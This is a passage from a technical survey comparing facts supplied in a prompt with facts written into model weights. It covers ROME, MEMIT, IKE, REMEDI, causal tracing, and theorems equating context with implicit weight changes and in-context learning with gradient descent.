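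## Editing experiments: a fact in the prompt compared with a fact written into the weights

In the conflict experiments, the model learned one answer in training and was given a different one in its prompt. Knowledge editing allows a cleaner comparison because researchers can supply the same new fact either way. They can write into the model's weights that the Space Needle is in Paris, or they can put the sentence "The Space Needle is in Paris" in the prompt. Since the fact is the same, any difference in the model's behavior must come from how it was supplied.

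### How a model recalls a fact it learned in training

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, studied how GPT-2 XL completes prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They used a form of activation patching called causal tracing. The model first processes the prompt normally, then processes it again with random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle", which usually prevents the correct answer. A third run keeps the noise but resets one vector to its value from the normal run. If this makes "Seattle" more likely again, that vector carries information the answer depends on.

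Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 (of 48) recovered 8.7 points. At the same token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and restoring attention outputs only 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve properties of the subject at the end of its name, and that attention in higher layers copies the result to the answer position.

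In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) worked out the later steps using GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. They applied the logit lens to the vector at the subject's last token and measured what share of the top 50 words occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. The share rose with depth to almost half. For "Iron Man", the words at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor". Switching off ten early feed-forward blocks at that token lowered the share by about 88%, while switching off ten attention blocks lowered it by less than 30%.

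The subject's vector therefore holds many facts, and the model has to select one. Blocking attention from the answer position to the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt, which specifies the kind of fact requested, cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so in earlier layers. This means the answer position receives information about the kind of fact requested before it receives information about the subject.

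Selecting the answer involves more than copying it from the subject's vector. In 68.2% of the prompts, at least one attention block added to the answer position a vector whose top word was the model's answer. In the subject's vector, that word ranked only about 1,000th on average. For around 30% of these additions in GPT-2 XL, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights link the subject to the answer, so the attention blocks also store some knowledge.

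### Writing a new fact into a feed-forward block

Meng and colleagues tested their account by inserting false facts with a method they call Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. It treats the second weight matrix $W$ of a feed-forward block as a memory. The block's hidden activations $k$ act as a key, and the output $Wk$ is the value stored under that key. (These are unrelated to the keys and values of attention.) Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

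1. ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$ by averaging the hidden activations at the last token of "Space Needle" over 50 short random texts that end with the name.
2. It searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block outputs it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "Space Needle is a" close to the original.
3. It changes $W$ so that $k_*$ now retrieves $v_*$, while disturbing other stored values as little as possible.

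The new matrix has a closed form:

$$\hat{W} = W + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

Here $C$ is the uncentred covariance of keys in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. For any other key $k$, the output changes by

$$\hat{W}k - Wk = (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k}{k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*}.$$

The fraction is 1 for the Space Needle's own key and close to 0 for keys that have little in common with it. The edit also shifts the output for a landmark with a similar key towards Paris, but by less.

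Meng and colleagues tested the edits on 7,500 false statements from CounterFact, a dataset they created for this purpose. The edited GPT-2 XL ranked the new answer above the old one for all of the original prompts and 96.4% of rephrased ones. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, it ranked the correct answer higher in 75.4% of cases, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Meng and colleagues later extended ROME into MEMIT, which spreads changes over several layers and can insert many facts at once.

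A fact written into the weights may still behave differently from one learned in training. Benz and colleagues used ROME on layer 17 of GPT-2 XL to change Elon Musk's birthplace to Germany. In the logit lens, "Germany" became the top prediction at layer 24, whereas in the unedited model "South" became the top prediction only at layer 42. This is one example, but it suggests that the edit overrode the usual process of recall instead of updating it.

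### Leaving the weights alone

In-context editing supplies the new fact as text in the prompt. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) defines it as joining an editing prompt to the question, and counts an edit as successful if the new answer becomes the most probable output. *Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version called IKE, which adds three kinds of worked examples. "Copy" examples repeat a new fact, "update" examples apply it to a rephrased question, and "retain" examples leave the answer to an unrelated question unchanged. On GPT-J, IKE performed about as well overall as strong competing methods.

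The two routes bring "Paris" into the network at different positions. After a ROME edit, the changed block adds the new information at the last token of "Space Needle" whenever the name appears, even if the text never mentions Paris. If the prompt says "The Space Needle is in Paris", causal masking keeps "Paris" out of the vectors at that first mention of the Space Needle. The vectors at a later mention could include it, but the model doesn't need them to, since Jumle's swaps showed that a model can retrieve a prompted fact in its late layers from the words that stated it.

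A fact written into the weights with ROME can be recalled only from the subject to the answer, so Meng and colleagues needed separate edits for "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle". A model can often use a fact stated once in the prompt in both directions, with the help of the pointers that Gur-Arieh and colleagues described.

### Similar activity at the answer position

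Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, compared four editing methods in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B: ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and IKE with 16 worked examples. They scored every attention and feed-forward block by how much its output changes the log probability of a word $y$:

$$S(y) = \log \frac{p(y \mid h + \delta)}{p(y \mid h)}.$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream before the block adds its output $\delta$, and the probabilities come from the model's output layer, as in the logit lens. Cao and colleagues subtracted each block's score in the unedited model from its score after the edit, then averaged the differences over about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

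Successful edits looked similar across all four methods. Attention blocks in the middle and late layers supplied most of the added support for the new answer. In the middle layers, attention and feed-forward blocks together reduced support for the old one. Feed-forward blocks did little to promote the new answer in GPT-2 XL but helped modestly in Llama 2.

This seems odd for ROME, which changes only a feed-forward block, but it happens because Cao and colleagues computed their scores only at the last token of the prompt. ROME's altered block acts earlier in the text, at the subject, and attention then brings the result to the last token. With IKE, attention brings the answer from the added text. Any fact that starts at an earlier position has to reach the last token through attention, so the shared pattern is not evidence that written and prompted facts are in the same place.

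The scores are also observational, like readings from the logit lens. The IKE comparison is between a bare question and one that follows 16 examples and a new fact, so some of the difference may come from the examples. A prompt with the examples but no new fact would separate the two effects.

Cao and colleagues intervened on activations with their own editing method, which shifts them towards those that accompany the new answer. In GPT-2 XL, shifting attention outputs in layers 15 to 40 produced the new answer in 98% of 120 cases. Shifting feed-forward outputs in the same layers produced it in 3%, and shifting attention outputs in layers 0 to 16 produced it in about 1%. Shifting attention outputs in the middle and late layers is therefore enough to change the answer, but this doesn't establish that IKE changes it in the same way.

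### Equal accuracy, unequal side effects

The same study measured the methods' accuracy and specificity on CounterFact. Accuracy is the share of edits after which the model gives the new answer, and specificity is the share of unrelated questions that the model answers as it did before the edit.

| Model | Method | Accuracy | Rephrased questions | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | IKE | 99% | 70% | 17% |
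| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 100% | 80% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | IKE | 100% | 89% | 34% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 100% | 81% | 91% |

ROME, which writes a fact into the weights, and IKE, which puts it in the prompt, both almost always produce the new answer, but IKE disturbs far more of the model's other answers. A ROME edit takes effect mainly where the subject's key appears, while the model can use a sentence in the prompt when answering any question that follows. Older models also tend to repeat a recent answer when they encounter a similar sentence, as Dotsinski and colleagues' replication showed for GPT-2 small.

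Specificity depends on whether the new sentence is in the prompt. In *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models* (Hernandez, Li and Andreas, 2023), putting the new fact before the question left GPT-J's answers about other subjects 100% intact, presumably because the questions about those subjects came without the added sentence. So IKE's low specificity mostly reflects trouble judging when a prompted fact is relevant, and is weak evidence of how well the model retains that fact.

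Both methods usually fail when later text disputes the edit. When the new answer was followed by "No, it can't be, this contradicts my understanding", GPT-2 XL kept to the edit in 6% of cases with IKE and 36% with ROME. Llama 2 kept to it in 0% of cases with IKE and 3% with ROME.

### Drawing conclusions from the new fact

*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) introduced RippleEdits, a benchmark that tests whether models get the consequences of a changed fact right. For example, if Lionel Messi joins another team, he may also change league and country. The paper's in-context method put the new fact in the prompt, in a single sentence beginning with "Imagine that". Averaged over all the tests, this method beat ROME, which writes the fact into the weights, by more than 10 points on the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX and by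 29 points on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

Cao and colleagues used 120 edits from the same benchmark and got very different results. In the table, a two-step question might ask for the profession of Prince's sibling after an edit gives Prince a new sibling. The next column covers questions that use another name for the subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". The last column covers facts the edit should not change, such as who Prince's mother is.

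| Model | Method | Two-step questions | Other names | Facts to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | IKE | 9% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 22% | 53% | 27% |
| Llama 2 7B | IKE | 6% | 5% | 86% |
| Llama 2 7B | ROME | 20% | 73% | 53% |

Part of the disagreement comes from how the studies selected their cases. Cohen and colleagues kept only edits that had worked and test questions the model had already answered correctly before the edit, so that missing background knowledge could not cause a failure. They left GPT-2 and GPT-J out of the in-context results because at most 20% of the edits met these conditions. Cao and colleagues included GPT-2 XL and chose their 120 edits by the types of two-step question that came with them.

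The prompts also differ. IKE's "retain" examples show the model how to ignore the new fact when a question is about something else, and the model may wrongly treat a two-step question as such a case. That would be consistent with Llama 2's high scores on facts the edit should not change and low scores on facts that follow from it.

The scores for other names are the hardest to trust. IKE gave the new answer to the original question in 93% to 96% of these edits, and a question that uses the subject's full name only requires the model to repeat that answer. Cohen and colleagues found at least 86.8% accuracy on this test in every setting they report. A score of 1% or 5% probably reflects the examples or the scoring more than the model's use of prompted facts, so Cohen and colleagues' results are the better guide to what a model can infer from a sentence it has just read.

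Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 failures per method. With the fact in the prompt, 71% of LLaMA's failures were answers like "unknown" or "a mystery", and only 11% were the old answer. With ROME, the figures were 45% and 20.5%. So when the fact was in the prompt, LLaMA often stopped giving the old answer even when it didn't produce the new one.

Models have particular trouble reasoning with facts edited into their weights. In *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), GPT-2 XL answered 61.5% of direct questions about facts written by ROME, but only 12.5% of questions that needed two to four steps. Tracing in the slightly smaller GPT-2 Large showed that a two-step question relied on more components than a direct question, with the additional ones concentrated in the middle and late layers.

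A likely reason is that ROME ties the fact to one layer and one name. A question about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain the name Prince, so the model has to identify the founder first. If it does so after the edited layer, the key for "Prince" forms too late to retrieve the new sibling. Every layer can attend to a fact in the prompt, so the model can still retrieve the sibling from there even if it identifies Prince in a late layer.

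### A good place to edit need not be where the fact was

Meng and colleagues took their successful edits as support for their account of where facts are stored. Edits carried over best to rephrased prompts at the layers with the strongest tracing effects, with a peak at layer 18 of GPT-2 XL. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) challenged this inference in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. ROME edits layer 6 of GPT-J by default because tracing results, averaged over many facts, point there. Hase and colleagues found that tracing is a poor guide to the best layer to edit, and that changing weights elsewhere can also replace a fact.

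All blocks add to the same residual stream, so an edited block can outweigh a fact that a different block contributes. The edit therefore shows that the model responds to new information inserted at that block, but not that the old information came from there.

Tracing is not very stable either. Benz and colleagues traced the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings of the prompt, and the strongest effect was at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording. The same caution applies to prompted facts, because a fact from the prompt may be readable elsewhere even if steering attention in layers 15 to 40 can insert an answer.

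### When the old answer comes back

Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, use the term "superficial editing" for edits that seem to work until the wording of the prompt changes. After one such edit, Llama 3 8B named Donald Trump as the president of the United States. When the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" was placed before the prompt, the model answered "Biden" again.

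Xie and colleagues tested three kinds of opening text. With ROME, the model returned to the old answer in 55% of cases when the text was a Wikipedia summary of that answer, 62% when it was the answer repeated, and 38% when it was a question containing the answer. These rates overstate how common the problem is, because they built the test set from cases that met their definition of superficial editing.

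To find the cause, the researchers ran the edited model with and without the opening text, then copied vectors from the run with the text into the run without it. At the subject's last token, the swaps had most of their effect in early layers, where they made the new answer less likely. At the prompt's last token, swaps in late layers put the old answer ahead of the new one. The logit lens showed that certain late attention blocks raised the old answer's probability, while feed-forward blocks lowered it. Early-layer swaps at the subject had not put the old answer back ahead, so it must have returned by another path.

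Xie and colleagues attribute the reversal to attention heads that still hold the original knowledge. That would fit Geva and colleagues' finding that some heads store facts in their own weights, which editing a feed-forward block does not change. However, the opening text always names or describes the old answer, so the heads may instead be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt. In that case, the experiment compares a fact written into the weights with a fact in the prompt, and late attention brings in the one from the prompt. Using an opening text about another politician would help distinguish the two explanations.

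### Twenty facts written one after another

O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, examined what happens to facts written into a model's weights as more are added. They trained Qwen3-4B in sequence on twenty invented facts, such as "Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C". They used ordinary training methods rather than ROME, and merged each update into the weights before training on the next fact.

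When the training data for each fact was one statement repeated, the final model answered 1% of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly. With 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46% correctly. In a further experiment, switching the data for later facts from repetition to varied examples raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points, while the way the model had learned the earlier fact had no clear effect.

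A fact that the model can no longer use may still have left a mark. O'Neill and colleagues tracked the log probability of a standard sentence stating each fact and measured how much of the original gain remained:

$$G = \frac{\log p_{\text{now}} - \log p_{\text{original}}}{\log p_{\text{written}} - \log p_{\text{original}}}.$$

A score of 1 means the sentence is as likely as it was right after training on that fact, and 0 means it is no more likely than in the original model. In 54 cases from the runs with repeated statements, the model answered every question about a fact wrong, but the median score was still 0.69. About 69% of the wrong answers in these cases contained material from a fact the model had learned later.

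O'Neill and colleagues interpret this as lost access rather than erasure, but they acknowledge that the evidence is indirect. A model can still assign a sentence high probability when it can't retrieve the sentence's content to answer a question. Later training on sentences of a similar form might also raise the probability of any sentence of that form, and the score doesn't subtract that effect.

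Restoring the facts to the prompt gave a more direct comparison. After twenty writes with varied examples, the model with the facts in its prompt correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required applying a fact or combining it with others. Without the prompt, its accuracy on such questions about the first nineteen facts was 45.6%. The prompt helped even though the training had damaged the model more generally, lowering its score on an unrelated set of tasks from 81.0% to 62.3%.

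### Does a prompted fact move to the subject?

All the weight edits concern facts that the model must produce without reading them in the prompt. They show that information at the subject's position can be enough for a correct answer. A fact in the prompt could work the same way if attention copied it to a later mention of the subject, but weight edits can't show whether this happens. Hernandez and colleagues developed REMEDI, a method that can test it more directly.

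REMEDI changes the vector at a subject while the model runs. It averages the model's vectors for a description, such as "plays the oboe", into $h_{\text{attr}}$, and computes

$$z = h_{\text{entity}} + W h_{\text{attr}} + b.$$

The new vector $z$ replaces the subject's vector $h_{\text{entity}}$ in one layer. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ so that the model then writes text that fits the description.

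REMEDI edits a model's output by adding a fact to the vector at the subject's name. In GPT-J, it made the new answer more likely than the old one in 98.2% of cases, compared with 80.2% when the new fact was placed before the prompt instead. In another test, the model read a sentence from someone's biography and had to name the person's occupation. It was right 55% of the time from the text alone and 71% of the time when REMEDI also added the sentence's information to the vector at the person's name. Evidently, reading the text did not always encode the fact at the name strongly enough to determine the answer.

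Hernandez and colleagues then used REMEDI to inspect unmodified vectors. Suppose the prompt says that London Bridge is in Arizona, and then asks where to travel to cross it. They computed the direction $d = Wh_{\text{attr}} + b$ for "is located in Arizona" and for "is located in London", and checked which one the bridge's vector matched better:

$$h_{\text{entity}}^{\top} d_{\text{London}} > h_{\text{entity}}^{\top} d_{\text{Arizona}}.$$

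If the inequality held, they predicted that the model would ignore the prompt and favour London.

The predictions had a correlation of 0.24 with the model's errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.18 for a standard probe for facts. A classifier that Hernandez and colleagues trained on examples of the model's errors reached 0.93, but it predicts only whether the model will fail, not which fact a vector holds.

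If GPT-J always moved a prompted fact to the subject before answering, the fact's absence there should have predicted failure much better. The correlation may be weak because the model often retrieves the fact from elsewhere in the prompt. REMEDI may also be testing for the wrong pattern, because Hernandez and colleagues trained it only on prompts that did not state the fact, and a model may encode a fact from the prompt differently from what REMEDI inserts.

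## Theory: context as a temporary change to the weights

In the editing experiments, researchers changed a model's weights so that it would behave as if it had read a new fact. Conversely, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) proved in *Learning without training* that any effect a prompt has on a transformer block's output could also be produced by a small change to the block's feed-forward weights. The theorem doesn't show that the model stores the prompt in those weights, even briefly, and its proof is short enough to see why.

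### The theorem and its proof

Take one block at one position, and ignore the residual connection for now. The attention block outputs a vector, and the feed-forward block multiplies it by its first weight matrix, $W$, before doing anything else. Let $a$ be the attention output when part of the prompt is missing, such as the sentence "My dog's name is Pepper", and let $a'$ be the output when that sentence is there. Dherin and colleagues define the change

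$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a'-a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^2}.$$

Adding it to $W$ and applying the result to $a$ gives

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + W(a'-a)\,\frac{a^{\top}a}{\lVert a\rVert^2} = Wa + W(a'-a) = Wa'.$$

So multiplying $a$ by the changed matrix gives exactly the same result as multiplying $a'$ by the original matrix. The rest of the feed-forward block then gets the same input in both cases, so it produces the same output. This holds whenever $a$ is not zero.

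For a small example, let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix},\quad a=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad a'=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

With the sentence in the prompt, the block computes $Wa' = (2,3)$. The difference $a'-a$ is $(0,1)$, $W$ turns it into $(0,3)$, and $\lVert a\rVert^2$ is 1. Therefore

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}0\\3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\3&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad (W+\Delta W)\,a = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\3&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2\\3\end{pmatrix}.$$

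$\Delta W$ is a column times a row, so it has rank one. Many other changes to $W$ would also make it send $a$ to $Wa'$, but Dherin and colleagues show that $\Delta W$ is the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. It also has no effect on vectors at right angles to $a$. In the example, both the old and the new matrix turn $(0,1)$ into $(0,3)$. ROME's edit has a similar form, but ROME writes it permanently into the weights.

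The residual connection requires a second change. In a real block, the vector that enters the feed-forward block also goes straight into the sum that the block outputs. If $a$ and $a'$ now stand for that whole vector, the block's output with the full prompt is

$$a' + W_2\,g(Wa') + b,$$

where $g$ is the nonlinear step, $W_2$ the second weight matrix and $b$ a constant vector called the bias. (This leaves out normalisation.) Changing $W$ corrects the middle term, but the sum still starts with $a$ instead of $a'$. Dherin and colleagues make up the difference by adding $a'-a$ to the bias. This second change is simply what attention contributed, moved from one term of the sum to another.

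The result extends to a stack of blocks, each of which needs its own change. The token's embedding is the same with or without the rest of the prompt. Once the changes make the first block's output match, the second block receives the same input at that position in both runs, and the same reasoning applies to each later block.

### Other positions and current architectures

*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, December 2025) extends the result to every position in the prompt, to later blocks, and to blocks that normalise their inputs in the way most language models do. With the right weight change, a block that receives only the prompt's last token can reproduce the original block's output at any other position. In the Pepper prompt, a block that receives only the final "is" could be made to output what the original block computed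 at "dog", but this would not show that the model stores "dog" in the weights it uses at "is".

Many current models have no bias in their feed-forward blocks, so the second change has to go somewhere else. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) shows that a rank-one change to the last feed-forward matrix is enough in Llama and Falcon models. Gemma models normalise the feed-forward output and multiply it by a learned scale vector, so the change goes into that vector instead. The paper also covers mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks.

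They reduce all these cases to two requirements. It must be possible to cancel any change in the block's input by changing the weights, and to add any vector to its output in the same way. A block that normalised its output without a trainable scale would fail the second requirement, but they know of no real architecture built that way.

All three groups checked the identity numerically.

| Study | Model | Task | Result |
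|---|---|---|---|
| Dherin and colleagues | 10 layers, vectors of 32 numbers | Linear regression | Block outputs agree to about $10^{-6}$ |
| Innocenti and Achour | 5 layers | Linear regression | Test losses match closely |
| Goldwaser and colleagues | Gemma 3 1B and 4B, Falcon-7B | Short replies to text prompts, and to an image with Gemma 3 4B | Same tokens in 32-bit arithmetic |

In the less precise 16-bit format that models often run in, the changed Gemma model picked the same token as the original model only 87.5% of the time, because the formula for the scale vector divides by numbers close to zero. A more stable version of the changes restored 100% agreement. Because the theorem is algebra, these tests could reveal only rounding errors or mistakes in the code, not how a model handles its prompt.

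### Why the identity does not locate a fact

Dherin and colleagues call the change to the weights "implicit" because it belongs to a different computation, which would give the same output but which the hardware never performs. Goldwaser and colleagues find the changes by first running the model with the full prompt and recording every block's output, so the changes describe the result of the ordinary computation.

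The weight change is also different for every query. Suppose another question gives $a=(0,1)$ without the sentence and $a'=(0,2)$ with it. The block should then compute $(0,6)$, but the changed matrix from the example gives $(0,3)$, the same output as without the sentence. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the changes for each new token, using the prompt and everything generated so far. In an ordinary run, the model carries over the key-value cache from one token to the next, not a changed matrix.

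The theorem also doesn't single out a layer. Goldwaser and colleagues point out that changing the final layer alone could in theory reproduce the effect of the whole prompt. In practice this caused numerical problems, but changing just the last few layers worked about as well as changing all of them. The researchers spread the changes over the network to keep each one small. If the same prompt can correspond to changes in every layer or only in the last few, we can't tell from the location of the changes where the model holds the dog's name.

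The theorem also holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of a model before training. Such a model can't answer a question about the dog, even though some change to its weights has exactly the same effect as the sentence about Pepper. The formula for $\Delta W$ uses only $W$, $a$ and $a'$, so $\Delta W$ can't contain any information about the fact that isn't already in them. If attention has not yet brought the name to the answer position, the weight change there won't contain the name. Researchers can examine $a$ and $a'$ directly with probes and activation swaps, and translating these vectors into a weight change shows nothing more about retention.

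I would read one of Dherin and colleagues' experiments in the same way. They replaced attention with a recurrent layer, an older design that folds the text into one running state, and found that the implicit changes no longer settled down as the prompt grew. They take this as an explanation of why recurrent networks learn poorly from prompts. But with the query fixed, the size of the step from one implicit change to the next is

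$$\lVert \Delta W_{i+1}-\Delta W_i\rVert = \frac{\lVert W(a'_{i+1}-a'_i)\rVert}{\lVert a\rVert},$$

where $a'_i$ is the layer's output after $i$ prompt tokens. The changes fail to settle because the layer's output does, so this restates the recurrent network's problem more than it explains it.

In the other direction, *Efficient LLM Adaptation with Forward-Only Passes* (2026) replaced trained weight changes with vectors added to the output at every position, and accuracy stayed nearly the same.

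### Does a model run gradient descent on its prompt?

The theorem belongs to an older debate about in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt. A model might, for example, read four film reviews labelled positive or negative and then label a fifth. Fine-tuning also teaches a model tasks from examples, using gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Several researchers have proposed that a model implicitly performs gradient descent when it reads examples in a prompt.

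Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a case where this is exactly true. Suppose the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, and a linear model $y = Mx$ has to fit them. The error is $\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i \lVert Mx_i - y_i\rVert^2$. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the prediction for a new input $x$ is

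$$(M+\Delta M)\,x = Mx + \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - Mx_i)\,(x_i^{\top}x).$$

The sum has the same form as an attention head without the softmax, the step that turns matching scores into weights. The new input $x$ is the query, each $x_i$ is a key, and each error $y_i - Mx_i$ is a value. For example, with the pairs $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$, $M=0$ and $\eta=0.4$, the prediction for $x=3$ is $0.2\times(2\cdot 1\cdot 3 + 4\cdot 2\cdot 3) = 6$, which is right because $y$ is always twice $x$.

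Von Oswald and colleagues then trained single attention layers of this kind on random regression problems. The trained layers made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, and their weights matched the construction. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) notes that a transformer needs particular weights to implement an algorithm. Training might never have found those weights, so it was important to test whether it did. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what full transformers do.

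In the same month, December 2022, Damai Dai and colleagues made a much stronger claim, arguing that GPT models trained on ordinary text in effect fine-tune themselves on the examples in the prompt. As evidence, they reported that examples in the prompt and actual fine-tuning changed a model's attention outputs in similar ways.

### Objections from pretrained models

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) repeated that comparison in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, using the same kind of 1.3-billion-parameter model. They found that the original score normalised the vectors before subtracting them, which can give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. Without normalising first, the average similarity over six datasets fell from 0.187 to 0.102, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

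They also scored models that had never been trained and so could not learn from examples. On the corrected score, the untrained model did at least as well as the trained one on four of five datasets. A second score, which compares changes in attention weights, weakened the claim less. On one dataset, the trained model scored 0.31 and the untrained one 0.05, though the untrained model scored slightly higher on two others.

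Deutch and colleagues also identify a structural mismatch. In fine-tuning, the change to a layer depends on error signals from the layers above it, but when a model reads a prompt, a layer can only use what the layers below have computed. They designed a version of gradient descent that follows this order. With this version, the average similarity rose from 0.102 to 0.167, which is still low.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the supporting experiments trained transformers specifically to solve regression problems from examples, whereas language models learn to predict ordinary text. They also tested LLaMA-7B and found that its predictions varied with the order of the examples in the prompt, whereas gradient descent on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Order affected the predictions more with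 prompting than with fine-tuning by two common methods that can depend on order. The model's ten most probable next words also overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order.

I find another of Shen and colleagues' arguments weaker. They point out that the construction by von Oswald and colleagues would make more than 99.99% of the entries in LLaMA's query and key matrices zero, while the real matrices are far less sparse. But von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the matrices need to match, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that they could not test every part of the network that might act as the small model being trained. Their results are strong evidence against the idea that prompting is equivalent to fine-tuning the whole model, but weaker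 evidence against a looser resemblance.

Dherin and colleagues avoid the restrictive assumptions, since their theorem allows ordinary attention and any prompt. As a prompt grows by one token at a time, the equivalent weights move through a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$, and they show that each move is a gradient step. However, they acknowledge that this is true of any sequence. If $G_i$ is the move from $W_i$ to $W_{i+1}$, it is a gradient step with learning rate $h$ for the loss

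$$L_i(W) = -\frac{1}{h}\,\mathrm{tr}(G_i^{\top}W),$$

where $\mathrm{tr}$ adds up the diagonal entries. The loss is built from the move it is supposed to explain, and it changes with every token.

Their better evidence comes from an experiment on a one-layer transformer. The implicit weight changes and those from actual fine-tuning reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. But the task was again linear regression, so the experiment doesn't address the objections based on pretrained language models.

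### One stated fact instead of many examples

Most of this debate concerns rules that a model has to work out from several examples. "My dog's name is Pepper" contains no such rule. With a single pair in the prompt and $M=0$, the formula for the gradient step becomes

$$\hat{y} = \eta\,y_1\,(x_1^{\top}x).$$

The layer returns the stored value $y_1$, scaled by how well the query $x$ matches the key $x_1$. This is an ordinary attention lookup. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads could be a special case of their mechanism. For a single fact, describing the lookup as gradient descent adds nothing to the explanations of retrieval supported by activation-swapping experiments.

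The theorem about weight changes does apply to a single fact, but only in the exact form that has to be recomputed for every query. Whether one fixed change could do the job is an empirical question. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, tested this with Gemma 3 1B. They collected $a_i$ and $a'_i$ at many tokens and looked for the matrix that comes closest to all the separate changes at once:

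$$\Delta W_{\text{fixed}} = \arg\min_{D} \sum_i \lVert D a_i - W(a'_i - a_i)\rVert^2.$$

They combined this with the average of $a'_i - a_i$, which is close to the average shift that Jumle tried to use as a memory. The matrix matters because its effect depends on the current state, and so can differ between questions.

The fixed weight change preserved instructions better than new facts. With a change computed from ten examples, the model added or multiplied three numbers without being told to, with 100% accuracy at its best training step. To test new facts, Mazzawi and colleagues invented dictionaries of keys and values and asked the model for the value of one key. With the dictionary in the prompt, the unmodified model scored 100% at every size. The table gives the changed model's accuracy without the dictionary, both for the question wording used to compute the change and for new wording.

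| Entries in the dictionary | Same wording | New wording |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 100% | 83.3% |
| 8 | 99% | 79.1% |
| 16 | 98% | 53.0% |
| 32 | 91% | 42.7% |

The perfect score for one entry does not show that the model can pick the right value, because a change that made it give that value in reply to anything would also score 100%. Larger dictionaries do require the model to choose, and on those the accuracy of the fixed change depends heavily on how the question is worded. Mazzawi and colleagues give no figures for the unmodified model on the reworded questions, so some of the drop in accuracy may come from the questions themselves. They attribute the drop to overfitting and suggest that better tuning could help.

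## Controlled text length: what remains as more text follows the fact

Most of the experiments on how models retrieve facts used short prompts, with the question soon after the fact. In the password study, Ju and colleagues kept the fact fixed and varied how much irrelevant text followed it, but their prompts always ended with a question about the password. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) left out the question and measured how much of a prompt still shows in a model's vectors while the model reads unrelated text.

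### The same text after two different prompts

One of Xiang's prompts is "The old fisherman pulled his red boat onto the beach and", and a second version has "blue" instead of "red". The same Wikipedia passage follows both. Because the passage is identical, any difference between the two runs at the same word of the passage must come from the prompt. At layer $\ell$, $t$ tokens into the passage, the difference is

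$$\Delta^{\ell}(t) = h^{\ell}_{\text{blue}}(t) - h^{\ell}_{\text{red}}(t).$$

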